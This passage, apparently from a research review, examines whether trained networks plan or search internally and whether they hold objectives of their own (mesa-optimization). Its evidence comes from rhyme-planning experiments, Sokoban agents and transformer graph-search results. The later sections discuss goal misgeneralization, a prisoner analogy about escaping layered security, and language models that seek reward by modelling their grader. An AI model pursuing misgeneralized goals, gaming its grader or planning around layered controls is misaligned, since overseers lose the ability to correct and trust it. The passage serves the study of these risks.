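Only Gemma-3-27B depended on the line break. Changing the activations there in the single most effective layer redirected 63% of its outputs (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). In early layers, changes at the last word of the first line controlled the rhyme. Around layer 30 of 62, those changes stopped working and changes at the line break started working. This crossover suggests that the model's later layers normally use the rhyme information at the line break, not only when researchers insert a rhyme there.

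Five attention heads carry most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. When Ma and Rui changed only what these heads carried from that word, they redirected 57% of outputs, or about 90% of the full effect. Changing the three heads that attended most strongly to the last word had almost no effect. Because the mechanism is so small and specific, the result is less likely to be a side effect of disturbing the network.

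The other large models encode the rhyme at the line break but get it from the last word of the first line. A transformer can look back at any earlier word, so it doesn't need to store a plan elsewhere. This also complicates the evidence from steering at the last word. The early layers at that position contain little besides the word itself, so changing them is much like changing the prompt, and the rhyme will change whether or not the model plans. To show planning, researchers also need evidence that the words leading up to the new rhyme change to prepare for it.

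Ma and Rui ran their replacement experiments on only five pairs of prompts, all of them couplets. Model size can't fully explain which models use the line break. Maar and colleagues, like Ma and Rui, found that steering at the line break worked well in Gemma-3-27B. They found the same in the much smaller Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. Llama-3.1-70B is far larger than either and doesn't use the line break. Something about the Gemma models' design or training may matter, but neither study identifies it.

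### Whole responses

Some researchers have claimed that models plan much further ahead. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks as probes on a model's activations at the end of a prompt, before the model had written anything. The probes could partly predict how long the response would be, how many steps of reasoning it would contain, which animal would appear in a story and which answer the model would choose after explaining its reasoning. They did better on larger models within the same family. For two tasks, the researchers also probed the model as it wrote, and accuracy started high, fell in the middle of the response and rose again toward the end.

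Dong and colleagues take this as evidence that models plan parts of the whole response in advance, but a prompt often contains good clues to its answer. For example, a hard math problem usually needs more steps than an easy one, so a probe could predict the length of a solution from signs of the problem's difficulty even if the model hadn't planned any steps.

To test the animal result, Hanna and Ameisen took a prompt that led a model to write about one animal and replaced its activations at the last token, in all layers, with those from a prompt that led to another animal. The model switched to the second animal less than 10% of the time, and in most cases kept the original one. This doesn't rule out a plan elsewhere, because the model could still attend to the earlier tokens of the original prompt. But it shows that the last-token activations have little effect on which animal the model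 writes about, even though a probe can predict the animal from them. The stories also showed no sign of backward planning. In one, "a small, curious fox" ran into a garage, and those adjectives would have suited many other animals.

In less constrained writing, information about future words fades quickly. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the token eight positions ahead no better than a guess based on word frequencies. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) also describes a sharp decline with distance in two models that generated series of random samples. Future tokens became much easier to predict from a model's activations as it wrote more. That could mean the model was settling on a plan, but a longer series also gives it more of a pattern to continue.

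### A newer model

The couplet experiment also works on a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of the model to describe its activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. The description of the activations at the line break repeatedly mentioned "rabbit".

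The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference at the line break. The model then wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit succeeded about half the time, with lines ending in "mouse" about as often as "house". Some of the other completions were odd, and the researchers think the edit did not give the model a fully coherent new plan.

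According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions sometimes include invented details, and the one for this couplet contained a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. The evidence for planning is therefore the change in the model's output, not the description. This evidence comes from a single couplet and covers planning only to the end of the next line, so it doesn't show whether more capable models plan further ahead than Haiku did.

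### Choosing a target is less than searching

In the couplet experiments, the model selects "rabbit" and then writes a line to fit it. This is looking ahead, but it is planning only in a weak sense, because the experiments don't show the sequence of steps or the evaluation that Bush and colleagues required of their Sokoban agent.

Some evidence suggests that models can plan toward several targets at once. Haiku had both "rabbit" and "habit" active, and suppressing one led it to use the other. Nainani and colleagues found a similar case when they asked the base version of Gemma 2 2B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, for a program to calculate tetrahedral numbers. The model had features for a "2" in the correct formula and for a minus sign in a wrong one. It wrote the wrong formula without intervention, but wrote the correct one when the researchers suppressed the minus sign.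 The instruction-tuned version represented only the correct target, so the extra training seems to have improved the choice between targets.

A model can have competing targets without searching, though. A language model gives several words some probability at every step, so a model that predicts the end of a line early will have several likely endings active. To search in the narrow sense, it would have to work out something about the line each ending would produce and use that to choose an ending. None of these studies found alternative second lines in the activations, or a score that depended on how good each line was.

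The inserted words hint that the models don't recheck their targets. Haiku wrote toward "green" and Opus toward "mouse", though neither word rhymes with "grab it". The Sokoban agent, by contrast, sometimes didn't follow an edited plan that would have trapped a box. The comparison isn't decisive, because the researchers may have inserted the words after a language model evaluates its options, or too strongly for it to reject them.

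The planning mechanisms also look specialized. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models use different circuits to plan articles and rhymes, and Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry rhyme information in Gemma 2 9B contribute little to answering questions. Hanna and Ameisen expect models to learn planning piece by piece, starting where it reduces the training loss most. This specialization fits a collection of learned rules that use predicted words better than it fits johnswentworth's general search module, which would accept any goal. However, the detailed circuit studies cover fairly small models, and larger ones might use more of the same circuits across tasks.

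A better test for search would use a poem in which an attractive first choice makes later lines hard to rhyme. Researchers could ask for four lines that all rhyme, and ban enough words to leave some sounds with only two or three usable rhymes. A model that looked ahead would avoid ending the first line with those sounds. Its activations might first represent such a sound and then drop it before the model wrote anything. If researchers could prevent the model from dropping it by disrupting its representation of the later rhymes, that would be good evidence that the model had compared possible futures.

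## How much search a network's computation can hold

A language model can aim for a rhyme with very little sequential computation, but comparing several possible lines would take much more. Search is only useful to a network with enough sequential steps to run it, so the case for internal search depends partly on how many steps a network has and how much it can do in each.

### One step per layer

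A transformer's layers run one after another. Within a layer, the network can do many calculations at once, but none of them can use another's result until the next layer. If every step of a search depends on the one before, a network with $L$ layers can take only about $L$ steps before it produces an output.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that works this way. The network was a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters, trained on random binary trees of 16 nodes. It received a tree's edges in shuffled order, along with the root and a goal, and had to write the path from the root to the goal. It wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

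The network works up from the goal because each node has only one parent, whereas a path down from the root could take the wrong branch at any fork. Suppose the path to the goal is 1, 4, 9, 2, 7. The first layer links each node to its parent. The second layer looks up the parent of 7 and finds 2, the third finds 9, the fourth finds 4 and the fifth finds 1. The network is at node 1, so it writes 4 next. With six layers, it can climb at most five edges.

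To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the output of a layer's attention head with its output for a different tree that had the same node at that height above the goal. The network performed almost as well as before on paths of up to five edges, as expected if the head only passes on that node.

For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores the resulting pieces of path at input positions it doesn't otherwise need, such as commas, and later joins the pieces that overlap. Disrupting the stored pieces had no effect on paths of up to four edges but a significant effect on paths of more than five. When a case is beyond the reach of its planning, this small network falls back on a heuristic of preferring child nodes that aren't dead ends. Climbing from the goal follows a single route, though, so it is not search in the narrow sense.

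### Going further by working in parallel

By joining pieces of path, a network can search a distance that grows much faster than its number of layers. Suppose the network has recorded which nodes are within four steps of each node. One layer can combine the records of nodes four steps apart to find every node within eight steps, and another layer can extend this to 16.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* uses this method to construct, for any $k$ of at least 3, a $k$-layer transformer that looks ahead

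$$1 + 2^{k-3}$$

steps. Three layers can look 2 steps ahead, five layers can look 5 and eight layers can look 33. Looking 1,000 steps ahead would take only 13 layers. The exponent is $k-3$ because the first two layers set up the records and the last one chooses a move. The look-ahead answers a yes-or-no question, which is whether the target is within range of a given neighbour. The network moves to the first unvisited neighbour that passes, even if another is closer to the target.

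Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied the simpler problem of whether two nodes are connected at all. They analyzed a simplified transformer and proved that $L$ layers are enough if connected nodes are never more than $3^L$ steps apart. They also showed that, with no negative weights, the network fails on some graphs where connected nodes are $3^L + 1$ steps apart.

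| Layers | Climbing one route | Look-ahead construction | Connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 steps | 2 steps | 27 steps |
| 5 | 4 steps | 5 steps | 243 steps |
| 8 | 7 steps | 33 steps | 6,561 steps |

These figures show what a network could do with suitable weights. They also assume that the input lists the whole graph and that the network has memory for every node. In chess, by contrast, the input contains only the current position. If each position has about 30 legal moves, there are about 810,000 possible sequences of four moves, and a network that examined them all in parallel would need room for the results. Depth limits how many steps ahead a network can look, while width limits how many alternatives it can consider at once. Sokoban is unusually easy in this respect because a single map of the board can hold many route segments.

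No fixed number of layers is enough for every problem. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) gave a transformer a starting point and the links of two chains in no useful order, and asked for the end of the chain containing the starting point. Assuming a widely believed conjecture, $\mathsf{TC}^0 \neq \mathsf{NC}^1$, they proved that a transformer of any fixed depth will fail to solve this reliably in a single pass once the chains are long enough. Roughly, the conjecture is that circuits whose depth grows slowly with the size of the input can do things that fixed-depth circuits can't.

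### What training finds within these limits

An eight-layer transformer could in principle look 33 steps ahead, but the one that Xu and colleagues trained on branching maps learned to look only three. Adding layers did not help, and much larger models did only slightly better. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned to look five steps ahead after fine-tuning. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, managed seven with solved examples in its prompt and its written reasoning switched off. The test was generous, since a model passed if its accuracy was detectably better than chance with at least one of the branch counts tested.

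Models that had learned the method on five-step problems could extend it to problems of up to eight steps. Their mistakes on longer problems were usually to name a later node on the correct branch instead of the first one. They seem to have worked back from the target and stopped too soon.

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Kim, He and colleagues, 2024) found that learning also becomes unreliable as graphs get larger. The networks received a graph with one-way links, a start and a goal, and had to name the next node on a path to the goal. In simple random graphs, the right choice rarely depends on looking more than one or two steps ahead, and a network trained on them did badly when it had to look further. The researchers therefore generated graphs in which every distance was equally common and shortcuts didn't work. After training on 883 million of these examples, a six-layer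 network was nearly perfect on graphs of up to 41 nodes. Its attention patterns showed that it merged records of reachable nodes, much as in the look-ahead construction.

They then trained eight-layer networks on graphs of different sizes, from 14 random starting points for each size. After 236 million examples, the share of networks that had learned the task was smaller for larger graphs, and almost zero for the largest. A lack of layers can't explain this, because eight layers that each double the range would cover far more than the distances in these graphs. A lack of parameters doesn't explain it well either. On 31-node graphs, larger models progressed faster at first but didn't consistently need less training to solve the task. One plausible explanation is that merging records improves the answer only when every merge along the path works, and larger graphs require more merges.

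Ye and colleagues have a more definite explanation for the connectivity problem. Their two-layer transformers were almost perfect on random graphs like those in training, but failed on nearly every graph made of two separate chains, even though the chains were short enough for two layers to handle. The networks had partly learned to count links, since two nodes with many links are usually connected in a random graph.

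The training data encouraged this heuristic. In some training graphs, connected nodes were too far apart for the network to trace the path, so counting links was the only way to answer correctly. When Ye and colleagues removed those graphs, the networks learned the general method and could also solve the chains. This complicates the argument that harder tasks favour search. If many training problems are too large for a network to solve by searching, it may learn heuristics even for problems it could have solved that way.

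### Memory and repeated computation

A network can compute for more steps than its depth allows in one pass if it can save intermediate results and continue from them later. Hubinger and colleagues called this ability statefulness and argued in 2019 that it favours mesa-optimizers. Requiring a network to finish all its computation before producing an output implicitly penalizes running time, which disfavours search. Saving intermediate results reduces that penalty. Their simple example was a recurrent network, and the Sokoban agents that keep improving their plans during extra thinking steps fit it well. They also described a network that could save information from one episode to the next, which they considered completely hypothetical at the time.

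*On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) treats a policy as a program with a limit on its running time. It proves that, for a wide range of limits, there are tasks where a policy with somewhat more time can do arbitrarily better than any policy within the limit. It also proves that on some tasks, a policy with too little time does as well as possible on the training problems but fails on longer ones. The proofs use the time hierarchy theorem from complexity theory and don't depend on an unproved conjecture. However, the tasks were specially constructed, so the proofs don't establish whether the same is true of chess or programming.

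In one set of experiments, a recurrent network repeated the same block of computation before each action. One task was Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a switch also flips its neighbours. With 10 repetitions, the network solved 72% of the training problems on a 4-by-5 board. A non-recurrent network with a similar number of sequential steps and about five times as many parameters solved 0.3%. So performance depends on more than the number of steps. Reusing the same weights probably makes learning easier, as it seems to in Sokoban.

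Ghugare and colleagues also trained a network with five repetitions on data collected by a network with only one. This produced most of the improvement on a box-moving task, which suggests that the additional computation mainly helps the network choose better actions rather than explore better during training. But a network can choose better actions without searching. The puzzle Lights Out, for example, can be written as a system of linear equations, and Gauss-Jordan elimination can solve it without trying any sequence of moves.

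### Writing the steps down

A chain of thought also gives a network memory and more steps. Each token it writes is followed by another full forward pass, which can draw on everything written so far. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore run up to 100,000 layers in sequence. The results of a pass's final layers can reach the first layers of the next pass only through the token the model writes. This limits how much information passes between them, but it is enough for many problems. Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the path back from the target. After only 20 training updates, the models solved problems that required 20 steps of look-ahead, the most the researchers tried.

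*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* constructs a two-layer transformer that explores a graph by writing down each node it visits. One attention head gives a high score to every neighbour of the current node but cancels the score of any node already in the text. Another head gives a lower score to the node from which the network first reached the current one. The network therefore moves to an unvisited neighbour if there is one, and otherwise goes back. Two layers are enough for it to back out of a dead end because the text replaces internal memory of where it has been.

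The paper also proves that training can find this behaviour, under restrictive conditions. The training examples all come from one graph pattern, in which a central node has several dead ends, with the nodes relabelled at random. Each example shows the search entering one dead end after another and backtracking. The first layer is fixed in advance, and training changes only the weights that determine where the second layer attends. The trained network can search any graph with the same number of nodes. The proof doesn't cover the deeper networks, so it is not evidence that training would find their exponential look-ahead.

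*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies a network that writes out its steps on the tree task from Brinkmann and colleagues. The network first writes the path from the goal up to the root, then reverses it.

### When reward teaches a network to think first

A network trained by reinforcement learning may have no written examples to copy and get a reward only for its final answer. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) ask when such a reward is enough to teach an agent to think before it acts. They define thinking as an action that earns no reward and changes nothing outside the agent, but leads it to act better afterwards.

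Suppose a reward loses a tenth of its value for each step of delay, so the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. Let $q$ be the value of the best action the agent could take immediately, and $v'$ the value of continuing after a particular thought. An update that improves the policy will choose the thought only if

$$\gamma v' > q$$

If $q$ is 0.50, a thought that raises the agent's prospects to 0.60 is worthwhile, because after the delay those prospects are worth 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54. A thought that raises them only to 0.55 is not worthwhile, because 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495, which is less than $q$.

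The agent must therefore already act better after some thoughts than without them. Hanna and Corrado suggest that pre-training on many tasks can provide this starting point. They pre-trained an agent to walk to one corner of a small grid after producing the letter A and to the opposite corner after producing B. They then rewarded it only for visiting both corners in order. It learned to produce A, walk to the first corner, produce B and walk to the second. A pre-trained agent that could not produce letters learned much more slowly, and agents without pre-training never learned the task.

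Language models seem to have a similar starting point. When Hanna and Corrado asked Qwen2.5-14B to add five four-digit numbers, its accuracy was 0.9%. It rose to 95.2% when the prompt included the correct partial sums. These left the model only one addition to do, which weakens the evidence. The result shows that useful intermediate text improves the answer, but not that the model would produce such text itself.

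Hanna and Corrado also proved that an optimal policy never thinks, because it could take the same action immediately and avoid the delay. But their proof assumes that the agent can compute the best action without thinking, which a network of fixed depth may be unable to do. Ghugare and colleagues proved that extra computation can be valuable even without pre-training. Further training might therefore remove some written steps as the network learns to do without them, while others remain necessary.

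Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that rewarding the final answer can teach a simple one-layer transformer to follow a chain by writing down one node after another. The training data must include enough problems that start near the end of the chain; otherwise, the network's behaviour hardly changes even after exponentially long training. These problems probably help because one step in the right direction noticeably improves the chance of a reward. With enough of them, the network learns to go straight to the end, although wandering back and forth could earn the same reward. A chain has no branches, however, so the result doesn't cover learning to choose between alternatives.

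### Trying, checking and giving up in text

Reasoning models apply the same idea to language. Hanna and Corrado describe how DeepSeek trained its model R1 on problems with checkable answers. The model earned reward for a correct answer and some for putting its reasoning between two markers. The check applied only to the answer, so the model could make mistakes in its reasoning and correct them without losing reward.

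This kind of training samples many responses and makes the choices in successful ones more likely. If responses in which the model checks its work succeed more often, the model will check its work more. It can learn to abandon a failing approach in the same way, without anyone writing a rule for when to give up. For example, a model that has to factor 8,051 might try dividing by 3, 7 and 11, then abandon this method as too slow. It might then rewrite 8,051 as 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which gives 83 × 97, and multiply the two numbers to check the result.

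This written reasoning is search in the narrow sense, since the model generates candidates, tests them and keeps one that works. It also comes close to the 2019 definition of mesa-optimization, because the search came from training and was not programmed by developers. Although the search takes place in text, it is arguably still internal, because the same network writes the text and acts on it, much as a recurrent network uses its saved state. The definition's other requirement, a represented objective, is harder to assess, because the prompt supplies the test for a good answer and the model would use a different test for another problem. The model can fairly be called a learned optimizer for the task it has been given, but this doesn't establish that it has an objective of its own. The written search may also contribute less to the answer than it appears to, if the model had settled on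 the answer earlier. Researchers can test this by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes.

Networks that can write out their search are probably under less pressure to learn long hidden searches. Results from Xu and colleagues suggest that written search is much easier to learn, and it lets each forward pass deal with a small part of the problem.

But written reasoning may increase the pressure for short hidden searches. Saparov and colleagues point out that a model that writes out its steps may still need to look ahead within a forward pass to avoid a wrong step. A model that chooses promising approaches will also reach the answer in fewer tokens, which matters if training penalizes long responses. Written reasoning might also make internal look-ahead easier to learn, because it breaks hard problems into short ones, and small transformers have learned to plan on short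 problems.

It is also unclear how much hidden search current models can do. Xu and colleagues tested only one kind of puzzle, with no credit for partial progress, and the limits they measured may not apply to the newest models.

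## Whether a learned planner has an objective of its own

A network that plans is a mesa-optimizer only if it scores its plans against an objective that it represents internally. The evidence for such an objective is much thinner than the evidence for planning. The boldest claim concerns the Sokoban agent. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, write that their work answers "in the affirmative" whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. (This is another version of the paper that Taufeeque and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.)

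### The Sokoban agent's value function

Researchers at FAR AI, an AI safety organisation, made a similar claim before anyone had worked out the agent's algorithm. In *Pacing outside the box*, which announced the release of their copy of the agent, they called it a clear-cut example of a mesa-optimizer. Their evidence was that the agent paced before it pushed boxes and solved more levels when given extra time. One commenter asked how they knew that the agent used this time to search rather than to extract more complicated features from the current position. Another thought that the agent seemed to plan but might not behave as a utility maximizer.

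The later discovery of the path channels, which hold the agent's planned routes, largely answers the first commenter and is also the main evidence that the agent has an objective. A conventional planner chooses among alternatives using a value function, which estimates how good a position or plan is. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the strength of the path-channel activations serves the same purpose, because when two directions conflict, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

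This value function differs from the training reward. The agent loses 0.1 points for every step, so a value function that matched the reward would favour shorter routes, but the path channels don't take length into account. The agent usually chooses the shortest route anyway, because all routes grow at about the same speed and the shortest one tends to connect first and then suppress the others.

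To separate the two explanations, the researchers built a level with a 13-square route and a 7-square route to the same target. They started the network with all but the last two squares of each route already in place. Both routes reached the target, but the longer one arrived with the stronger activation, and the network chose it. The researchers attribute this to the strong weights for extending a route in a straight line. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, the network chose the short route.

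Taufeeque and colleagues call the mismatch with the reward benign. Choosing the longer route would add roughly six steps and reduce the reward by about 0.6 points, while finishing the level earns 10. The agent also never starts an ordinary level with two half-finished routes in its memory, so training put little pressure on it to correct the mismatch.

### Whether the objective is represented

Hubinger and colleagues require an objective function that the system represents "explicitly", but they don't define that word, and whether the Sokoban agent meets the requirement depends on how the word is defined.

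There is a good case that the agent qualifies. The activations are graded quantities that the network computes from the positions of boxes, walls and targets, and the interventions at walls confirmed that they help determine which parts of a plan the network keeps. The definition doesn't require a single number for each plan, so a score spread over many squares could still count. The missing step penalty is also consistent with the definition, because training only has to find a criterion that earns reward on the training levels, and that criterion need not match the reward elsewhere.

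The case against the planner having its own objective starts with the two-route experiment. An objective function should rank the same candidates in the same order each time, but here the order depended on how much of each route was already in place. The timing of the process and the strength of certain weights decided between them. Similarly, when two routes are equally good, the network may choose "down" over "right" because the "down" channel reinforces itself slightly more. This seems a poor reason to conclude that the agent values moving boxes down.

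A defender could reply that the numbers in a handwritten search also change as the search proceeds. The number of visits AlphaZero makes to a move depends on how long it has searched, and this doesn't mean that AlphaZero has no objective. But AlphaZero also has a separate estimate of the game's result, which guides those visits, whereas the path activations seem to reflect both how far a route has progressed and how promising it is.

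Perhaps the agent's objective is closer to a test of whether it has reached a goal than to a score. Depth-first search can solve a maze without scores if it can recognize the exit, and most people would accept "reach the exit" as its objective. The Sokoban agent has channels that mark the targets, and its weights extend routes from boxes and targets until they meet, so we could say that its objective is to connect boxes to targets. The network explicitly represents where the targets are, but the rule that boxes should go there is only in the weights that build the routes.

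Even this objective applies to one box at a time, because the network plans for each box separately. Each layer also has its own version of the plans and values. Taufeeque and colleagues have not identified a quantity for comparing complete solutions of a level, although completing the level earns most of the reward.

The agent does estimate future reward explicitly, through a value head like those in many agents trained by reinforcement learning. Training uses the value head's predictions to measure whether an action turned out better than expected. Taufeeque and colleagues think the value head probably counts the active squares in the path channels, which would roughly measure how much work remains. But the value head takes the finished plan as input and doesn't choose the next move. The part of the network that most directly estimates the base objective therefore doesn't select plans.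 Leela's chess network has a similar split, since its value head often scores the winning move above the one its policy head favors.

The Sokoban agent is a mesa-optimizer in a weak sense, because it searches for routes that meet a criterion it learned in training. The evidence doesn't show that it evaluates outcomes against a separate objective. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of conference slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, reports only "sort of a value function" but still calls the agent a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer. The slides define a mesa-optimizer as an AI that optimizes a goal and is itself the product of an optimizer. The agent meets this definition much more easily than one that requires an explicit representation of the goal.

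### Optimizers that are hardly agents

An earlier FAR AI project found an even simpler candidate. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a network that learned to mark the path between two points in 9-by-9 mazes and could then do so in a 33-by-33 maze. Judging from its successive outputs, it works roughly as follows:

1. It gives dead ends negative values and the two endpoints positive values.
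2. It spreads these values along the corridors.
3. At each junction, it waits until values have arrived from all but one of the branches.
4. If they are all negative, it makes the junction negative too. If one is positive, it makes the junction positive.

The squares that remain positive form the path. The post calls this network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but considers its range of possible goals too limited to reveal much about more capable mesa-optimizers. The network also doesn't need to choose between routes, because these mazes have only one path between any two points.

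Transformers that learn from examples in their prompt are a more widely discussed candidate. Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) argued that some transformers perform linear regression on such examples and are therefore mesa-optimizers. Suppose the prompt contains pairs of inputs and outputs, $(x_i, y_i)$, followed by a new input $x$. Linear regression looks for weights $w$ that make the squared error as small as possible:

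$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i (w^{\top}x_i - y_i)^2$$

One step of gradient descent from $w = 0$, with step size $\eta$, gives $w = \eta\sum_i y_i x_i$. The prediction for the new input is then

$$\hat{y} = \eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i^{\top}x)$$

A simplified attention head can compute this sum in a single layer. It compares the new input with each earlier one, weights each earlier output by the similarity, and adds up the results. If the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3 and $\eta = 0.2$, the prediction is 0.2 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 6, which continues the pattern. Further layers can carry out further steps.

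The attention head produces the result of a gradient step directly, without computing the squared error. So although this looks like optimization inside a forward pass, with an objective we can write down exactly, the objective is explicit in our description of the network and not necessarily in the network itself. The same problem arises with the Sokoban agent.

Taufeeque and colleagues describe in-context regression as "hardly agentic". It selects a line that fits some numbers, which improves a prediction, but it doesn't select actions for their effects on the world. An objective of fitting the prompt also gives no reason to influence anything outside it. Hubinger and colleagues worried most about optimizers whose objectives and search procedures generalize to the real world, and those of in-context regression do not.

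Learning within an episode may also consist only of following a rule about what to do after each result. For example, an agent that faces several slot machines has to try them to find out which pays best. A policy can do this without any change to its weights by trying each machine and then sticking with the best one.

Hubinger and colleagues cited recurrent networks that had learned optimization algorithms as evidence that a planner's optimization steps might also come entirely from training. In-context regression makes this more plausible because it suggests that training can find a procedure that improves an answer step by step. But it leaves open whether training would also produce an objective about future states of the world.

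### Whether people fit the definition

Humans are the standard example of a mesa-optimizer. Evolution selected them for passing on their genes, yet few people care how common their gene variants become, and many choose not to have children. In the 2019 post *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Matthew Barnett argued that humans don't meet the definition. Barnett suggested that people rely mostly on heuristics when they make decisions, and usually consider at most three or four alternatives. Barnett also saw little reason to think that the brain compares those alternatives using an explicit objective function.

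One commenter objected that the September 11 attackers must have searched for plans that would achieve their aim. Barnett agreed that careful deliberation could count as search, such as listing every option with its downsides and choosing the one whose downsides were smallest, but thought that most human behaviour was different. They also disagreed about the meaning of "explicit". The commenter suggested that the connections between neurons might encode an objective function, and asked why that would not be enough to make it explicit. Barnett considered information explicit only if someone could easily extract it, and thought that extracting a consistent reward function from a brain would be very difficult.

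Another commenter replied with a story about three prisoners. Alice thinks only about escape. Carol never plans to escape but would walk through an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the remaining hour working on an escape. If the prison has five independent layers of security, each 90% reliable, Carol has a 99.999% chance of staying inside, because all five would have to fail by chance at the same time. Bob, like Alice, will look for a way to make them all fail together.

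Bob usually behaves like Carol, but for security purposes he is like Alice. The commenter concluded that what matters is whether optimization explains more than a negligible part of a system's behaviour, not whether it explains all of it. This answers Barnett's point about how rarely people deliberate, but not the point about explicit objectives, because Bob could plan an escape without having a single function that ranks everything he might want.

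Barnett wanted to focus on "malign generalization", where a system trained for one purpose does something else after deployment that is worse than failing completely. Whether the system searches or has an objective then becomes a separate question. The post traces the term to Hjalmar Wijk, and a commenter pointed out that Wijk had taken it from Paul Christiano. In the discussion, Rohin Shah distinguished three versions of the concern:

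- **General:** the system generalizes in some harmful way.
- **Middle:** it makes sense to describe the system as pursuing a goal, and the goal differs from the one used in training.
- **Specific:** the system contains an explicit search algorithm, an explicit world model and an explicit utility function.

Shah worried that readers of the 2019 paper would focus on the specific version, and wanted them to test their proposed solutions against the middle one. One of the paper's co-authors largely agreed and was willing to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimizers, but thought it worth keeping the claim that a system's goals can differ from the criterion used to select it.

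Barnett suggested that we could attribute goals to a network whenever doing so helps us predict its behavior, an approach the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance. By this standard, humans and probably most capable agents would have goals. It would also be much easier to conclude that planning tasks produce mesa-optimizers, because almost any agent that does well on such tasks is easier to predict if we describe it as having a goal. That conclusion would depend little on what researchers find inside the network.

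The narrow definition has a practical advantage if it applies. One commenter suspected that the most worrying models do search internally, and hoped that researchers could separate such a model into parts and inspect them. Barnett warned that if a network has no clean internal objective, researchers could waste a lot of effort trying to extract one.

### Wrong goals without demonstrated search

A network can pursue the wrong goal competently whether or not it searches. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known case in which an agent learned to run to the right through a video game level instead of collecting the coin that earned its reward. If the coin is always at the right-hand end during training, running right and seeking the coin earn the same reward. When the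 coin is elsewhere, the agent still handles the level skilfully but goes to the wrong place.

Barnett's post gives an example of wrong behaviour that doesn't seem to require search. An agent in a maze earns reward by opening chests with keys. If keys are scarce in training, going to the nearest key is a good rule. In a new maze with many keys and few chests, the agent might still follow that rule and collect keys it can't use. A small network could do this just by following a wall until it sees a key and then moving toward it, though someone watching might conclude that it was planning to maximize its number of keys.

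Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this kind of problem on a larger scale. They trained agents on one or more tasks in sequence, using more than 100 training pipelines, and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Salient features helped explain how the agents behaved there. Red doors are salient, for example, so an agent might go to red objects without comparing routes.

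Some networks do represent what they are heading for. In 2023, Mini and colleagues studied a maze-solving agent that went to the wrong places in some mazes. According to the summary in *Searching for Goals*, the agent represented a feature that was imperfectly correlated with the real goal, and the researchers could change where it went by editing that representation. This is better evidence of a represented goal than anyone has found in the Sokoban agent, because researchers seem able to change the maze agent's goal separately from the rest of the network. The Sokoban agent does a limited search, but its goal isn't clearly separate. The summary doesn't describe the maze agent comparing plans, however, so search hasn't been demonstrated there. An agent could represent a destination and simply move toward it, as a heat-seeking missile does.

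*Searching for Goals* attempts something similar with a more complicated agent. If a network has a general planner and a separate goal, researchers could replace the goal and let the planner pursue the new one, an idea known as "retargeting the search". The post says this isn't feasible in Sokoban, so it uses Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, where an agent has to gather resources, make tools and fight monsters. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained for a billion steps.

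Probes could predict the agent's likely goals from its activations, but equally simple probes did about as well with only the agent's observations. For example, if an agent has the materials for a tool, its next move is easy to guess. Adding the probes' directions to the agent's activations did not make it pursue other goals. The post concludes that the agent doesn't seem to represent explicit goals. This evidence covers only representations that a linear probe can read and goals that the investigators thought to look for.

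Changing the weights worked much better. The researchers trained copies of the agent further with a different reward, such as one only for killing cows. They then transferred the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough to make the original agent perform as well as the retrained copy on the new objective.

These weights might evaluate actions for a particular goal, or they might strengthen the agent's existing reflexes. The post favours reflexes because it found no sign of long-range planning and each set of weights seemed to serve one specific goal. Johnswentworth's argument for general-purpose search predicts a common mechanism that could accept any goal, which the agent apparently lacks. So it is possible to redirect an agent toward a new goal even if it has neither a planner nor a separate representation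 of its goal.

### What reward teaches language models to pursue

Language models might learn to pursue reward itself, because they can represent the process that scores them. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader might be a program that checks code or another model that scores answers.

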